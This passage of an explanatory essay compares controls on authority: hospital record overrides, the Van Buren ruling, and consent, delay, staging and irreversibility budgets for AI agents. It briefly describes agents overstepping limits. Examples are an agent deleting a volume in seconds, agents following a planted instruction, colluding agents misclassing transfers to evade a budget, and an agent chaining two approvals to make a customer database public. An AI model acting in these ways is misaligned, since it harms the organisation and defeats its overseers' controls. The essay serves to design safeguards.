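- Reversibility: the organisation can undo an action that turns out to be wrong.

Consent and reversibility reduce authority in Miller and Shapiro's sense because they limit what one person can bring about alone or permanently. Review and penalties don't reduce that authority, but they give people reasons not to use it.

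In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a form of consent they called "separation of privilege". Their examples were a bank's safe-deposit box, which opens only with two keys, and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the command. On a computer, when one administrator asks to delete a database, the system could hold the request until a second administrator, using a separate login, has seen the exact command and approved it. One careless, deceived or dishonest person then cannot destroy the data alone. But the first administrator must not be able to reset the second one's password or create a new administrator account, since either power would let them approve their own request.

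Consent also requires a second person to be available. Hospitals can't count on that at three in the morning, so they depend much more on review.

### Emergency access to patient records

A hospital's record system normally opens a patient's record only to staff involved in that patient's care. In an emergency, staff can override this restriction by entering a reason, which is called "breaking the glass". The system then opens the record and logs what they do. Hystad (2014), in the Norwegian master's thesis *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, explains that most security-critical systems refuse access when there is doubt, but a hospital system has to allow it because missing information can harm the patient.

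*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a hospital record system that made heavy use of such overrides. It found that staff used overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. According to Hystad, Røstad later analyzed eight hospitals in central Norway and found that overrides accounted for 17 percent of all record openings in one month.

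Few of these were emergencies. The hospitals had a separate emergency route, which staff hardly ever used. The 17 percent went through a general override for legitimate work that the access rules hadn't foreseen. In Norwegian hospitals, this kind of override covers patients who haven't been admitted yet, are on another ward or have already gone home. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites what seems to be the same research and reports that about 45 percent of users had opened records this way, for roughly half of 100,000 patients. These figures can be consistent with the 17 percent because staff open each patient's record many times.

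When overrides are common, reviewing them all is impractical. At Rikshospitalet in Oslo, staff looked up records more than a million times in October 2010, and an earlier project there had found that overrides accounted for about 15 percent of opened documents. If that share still held, there were about 150,000 overrides to check that month. At two minutes each, checking them would take 5,000 hours, or a month's work for about 30 full-time reviewers.

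Røstad and Edsberg found that many of the reasons staff gave were standard phrases or uninformative, which, together with the size of the log, made it infeasible to audit the log for misuse. In 2014, Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, found a similar problem at four large hospital trusts, whose systems accepted any word or character as a reason (*Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*). None of the trusts systematically checked its logs on its own initiative, so whether they discovered snooping depended largely on chance. At two of the four, staff had also borrowed each other's logins, in which case the log names the wrong person.

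Software can narrow the search for snooping. Hystad describes a pilot at Oslo University Hospital that ended in 2012. A program compared 7.3 million lookups with eight suspicious patterns and gave 150 of the lookups an especially high score. The hospital passed 29 on to the heads of the clinics concerned. That number is manageable, but those figures don't measure how much snooping the program missed.

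*Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) describes a program that looks for an innocent explanation for each access, such as an appointment, and leaves the unexplained ones for a person to review. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that the program could explain over 94 percent of accesses. But the University of Michigan's health system logged more than 4 million accesses in one week, so even at that rate about 240,000 would be left to review.

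Denmark relies partly on patients to detect improper access to their records. According to *Nationwide citizen access to their health data*, patients receive a letter if a family doctor or specialist with no treatment relationship to them has opened their record. Patients know which doctors they have seen, while a hospital reviewer has to reconstruct this. The authorities also check a random sample of the access logs twice a year. They find a small number of abuses annually, some serious enough to lead to a criminal sentence.

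Review can also affect people who are never investigated, though not always for the better. Hystad cites a survey in which 5.1 percent of respondents had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the log would show they had opened it. In a later survey, 14.7 percent agreed at least partly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they needed for their work.

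A hospital could instead limit which records breaking the glass opens. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a system that infers the type of emergency and issues a signed, expiring token for only the relevant records. This would limit snooping even if nobody read the log. However, if the system inferred wrongly, it could withhold a record the doctor needs, which is the danger that overrides exist to prevent.

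### Van Buren v. United States

Misuse can be penalized only if a rule covers it, and a rule about access may not cover someone who uses valid access for a bad purpose. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took a bribe to look up a license plate in a law-enforcement database. His login was valid, but his department allowed him to use the database only for police work.

Prosecutors charged Van Buren under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Act makes it a crime to "exceed authorized access", which means using authorised access to a computer to obtain information one is "not entitled so to obtain". On 3 June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had not done this.

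Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion depended on the meaning of the word "so". Mann explains in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* that Barrett took it to refer back to the only method the definition had mentioned, using a computer one is authorised to access. The question was therefore whether Van Buren was allowed to get the information through that computer, whatever his reason. An employee who is allowed to open Folder Y commits no crime under this law by opening it for a forbidden purpose, but may commit one by getting into Folder X, which is off limits.

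Barrett also pointed out that the same law forbids accessing a computer "without authorization", which depends only on whether the gates are "up or down". She reasoned that it would be odd for purpose to matter for information inside the computer but not for the computer itself. She added that the government's reading would have made criminals of millions of people who break a website's terms or an office policy, for instance by using a false name on Facebook.

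Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito, thought the important word was "entitled". The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) summarises their argument that people are entitled to do something only when they have proper grounds, and that Van Buren had none. Thomas compared this to trespass, which someone can commit by entering land for a purpose other than the one permitted. The ABA Journal quotes another of his comparisons, to a valet who may park a customer's car but "cannot take it for a joyride".

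In the terms used here, the majority made this crime depend on permission, while the dissent made it depend on mandate. The dissent is closer to how employers think about access. But the majority had good reason to be cautious, because the government's reading would have let any employer or website define a federal crime by writing a policy.

Other rules still applied, and Van Buren lost his job. The Congressional Research Service lists laws that may cover other insiders, including those on trade secrets, wire fraud, espionage and the privacy of health information, but notes that some misuse may fall outside all of them. In a footnote, the Court left open whether limits on access have to be technical or can be set by a written policy. An employer might therefore be able to put a folder off limits through policy alone, but can't rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to enforce a rule about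 why someone with access opens it.

### Which arrangements suit an AI agent

An agent can't lose its job or go to prison, and Parkinson and colleagues point out that it doesn't fear audits either. Developers can penalise a model during training, as Yang and colleagues did for needless use of powerful tools, but this makes misuse less frequent and doesn't rule it out. Penalties can still influence the people who deploy an agent. A company that has to pay for damage its agent causes has a reason to restrain the agent with a narrower token or an approval step.

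Review of an agent's actions can come too late. An agent's log can be more complete than a hospital's, and software can read it quickly, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and the volume was gone before anyone read the log. Review is more useful for deciding what access to grant next time. Røstad and Edsberg found that when hospital staff did give informative reasons, these showed which needs the ordinary rules should have covered. An agent's refused requests could show the same thing.

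Consent transfers better to agents, because it applies before the action and delay is not a problem for an agent. It still needs a reviewer who pays attention, and people who see too many requests stop reading them.

Two-person consent works because two people seldom make the same mistake at the same time. Using a second AI agent as the reviewer may not add the same protection, because it may make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a deceptive document fools one reviewer 5 percent of the time. If a second reviewer's errors are independent, the document fools both in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of cases. If the second reviewer is a copy of the same model reading the same document, the document could fool both in close to 5 percent of cases. A different model that sees only the user's request and the proposed action would probably be a better second reviewer, since it doesn't read the document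 itself.

### Delay and staging

How much reversibility helps depends on the action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes by what it would take to reverse them:

| Class of action | Example | Cost of reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Looking up a price | None |
| Has an exact inverse | Renaming a file | Usually small |
| Allows only compensation | Placing an order that has a cancellation fee | Unavoidable once the agent has acted |
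| Allows no compensation | Emailing a secret to a stranger | No remedy exists |

The drawbacks in the last two rows come from the actions themselves, so even a better agent can't avoid them once it has acted. But designers can often move an action to a higher row before the agent takes it.

Delayed deletion does this for stored data, as with Railway's 48-hour window or the 30-day holding area for a shared folder. The system should disconnect a deleted database immediately, so that any program that needs it fails while people can still restore its contents.

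The agent must not be able to skip the wait. If its credential also lets it empty the holding area or shorten the period, it can still destroy the data immediately. Delayed deletion also uses extra storage and conflicts with requests to erase personal data promptly. A company can handle those requests through a separate route that a person must approve.

Staging is the equivalent for changes. The agent works on a copy, and a person or a test compares the copy with the original before the change goes live. The change can then go live in steps. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 crashed 8.5 million computers. If the company had first sent it to a random 1 percent of them and waited for reports, about 85,000 would have crashed.

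Some actions can't take place on a copy because they involve another party, but a system can still postpone them. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) mentions one such system, Atomix, which holds back an agent's outside actions until it is safe to settle them. A payment that waits in a queue for an hour is easy to cancel during that time, but recovering it once it has gone through may take a lawsuit. The delay is a drawback when the task is urgent, so it suits routine invoices better than a share purchase.

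### Charging for what cannot be undone

An organisation can't delay everything, and small irreversible losses add up. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose limiting the total with an *irreversibility budget*, which counts the loss that would remain from each action after every attempt at recovery. A cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract may all have the same face value but leave very different losses.

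A trusted program outside the agents keeps the account:

1. An agent proposes an action. The program identifies its type from the tool and the request, never from the agent's own description. If it can't tell, it uses the most expensive type that matches.
2. It looks up the charge, which is a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain.
3. It checks the balance of the agent, of the workflow the agent belongs to, and of the owner. If the charge would take any of them over its limit, it refuses the action.
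4. Otherwise it reserves the amount. It confirms the charge when the action goes through, or returns it if someone cancels the action.

If B is the budget, R the total already reserved or spent, and c the new charge, the program allows the action only if

R + c ≤ B.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler give the example of a company with 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company can tolerate an unrecoverable loss of $250,000 a day. On average, it would recover 75 percent of the value of a mistaken order. To be cautious, the program charges 52 percent of an order's value against that limit, because the actual loss stays below that share 95 percent of the time.

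Suppose a supplier warns of a price rise, and all 50 agents try to place a $40,000 order at once. Each order is within the agent's own limit. The charge for each is 0.52 × $40,000 = $20,800, so the budget has room for 12:

| | Limit on each order only | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| Orders placed | 50 | 12 |
| Money committed | $2,000,000 | $480,000 |
| Total charge | none | $249,600 |
| Average loss if all the orders are mistakes | $500,000 | $120,000 |

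A thirteenth order would raise the total charge to $270,400, so the program rejects it. A person can approve further orders, but the system records them in a separate account and doesn't raise the budget.

In 300 simulated days of this kind, with orders of varying size, limits on individual orders let losses exceed the company's tolerance every time, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents, the factor was 48. The shared budget always kept losses within the tolerance. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces, the individual limits let the whole sum through, but the shared budget let through only $459,000, however small the pieces were.

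The simulation also shows that a control that reacts to losses can act too late. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested a circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once actual losses reach the limit. With instant information, losses ended 3 percent above the limit. When the information was delayed by as long as the rush of orders lasted, losses reached 2.2 times the limit.

The drawback of the budget is lost business. It allowed all the routine orders before the rush but only 14 percent of those during it, and once the money was spent, ordinary orders had to wait for the next refill. If the price rise was real, many of the refused orders would have been good ones.

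The guarantee also depends on the charges being accurate. When the program charged half the correct amount, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32 percent of runs. When colluding agents got final transfers classed as refundable, losses exceeded it in 77 percent. Even when charges were set honestly, losses exceeded it in 59 percent of runs if the event that caused the rush also cut the average recovery from 75 to 25 percent. This could easily happen, since a company that has to resell the goods from 50 mistaken orders at once will probably get a poor price.

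Many agents acting alike is a realistic worry. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined recorded AgentDojo runs in which agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84 percent of the agents that encountered a given instruction took the same outside action. Fifty employees would be unlikely to fall for one trick so uniformly. The purchasing results come from a simulation whose designers chose the prices, and nobody has yet shown that a company could set such prices well for real agents.

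### Disclosures and harmful sequences

Disclosures belong in the bottom row of the table of actions. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler concede that exposed data and damaged reputations don't convert neatly into money, and suggest that they may need separate budgets. But a budget that permits a few leaks a day makes little sense if one leak could contain every customer's record. Parkinson and colleagues suggest a ban or case-by-case approval for irreversible actions, and either suits disclosures better than a budget.

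Delay can help only while the data is still inside the organisation. Holding outgoing mail in a queue for an hour gives the sender time to withdraw a message and a reviewer time to read it.

Approving actions one at a time can also miss harm that comes from combining them. Suppose an agent asks one administrator for permission to copy the customer database into a storage folder, which looks like a routine backup. The next day it asks another administrator to make that folder public, as the company often does with folders of product photographs. Both administrators check honestly, and each request is reasonable on its own, but together the two approvals make the customer database public.

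Undo would have worked after the first step but not after the second. The irreversibility budget might not help either. It catches many small losses that add up, but here the first step loses nothing, and the program would count the second step's loss correctly only if it took the folder's contents into account. Similarly, the second administrator would see from the request that the customer database was about to become public only if it listed the files in the folder, not just the folder's name.
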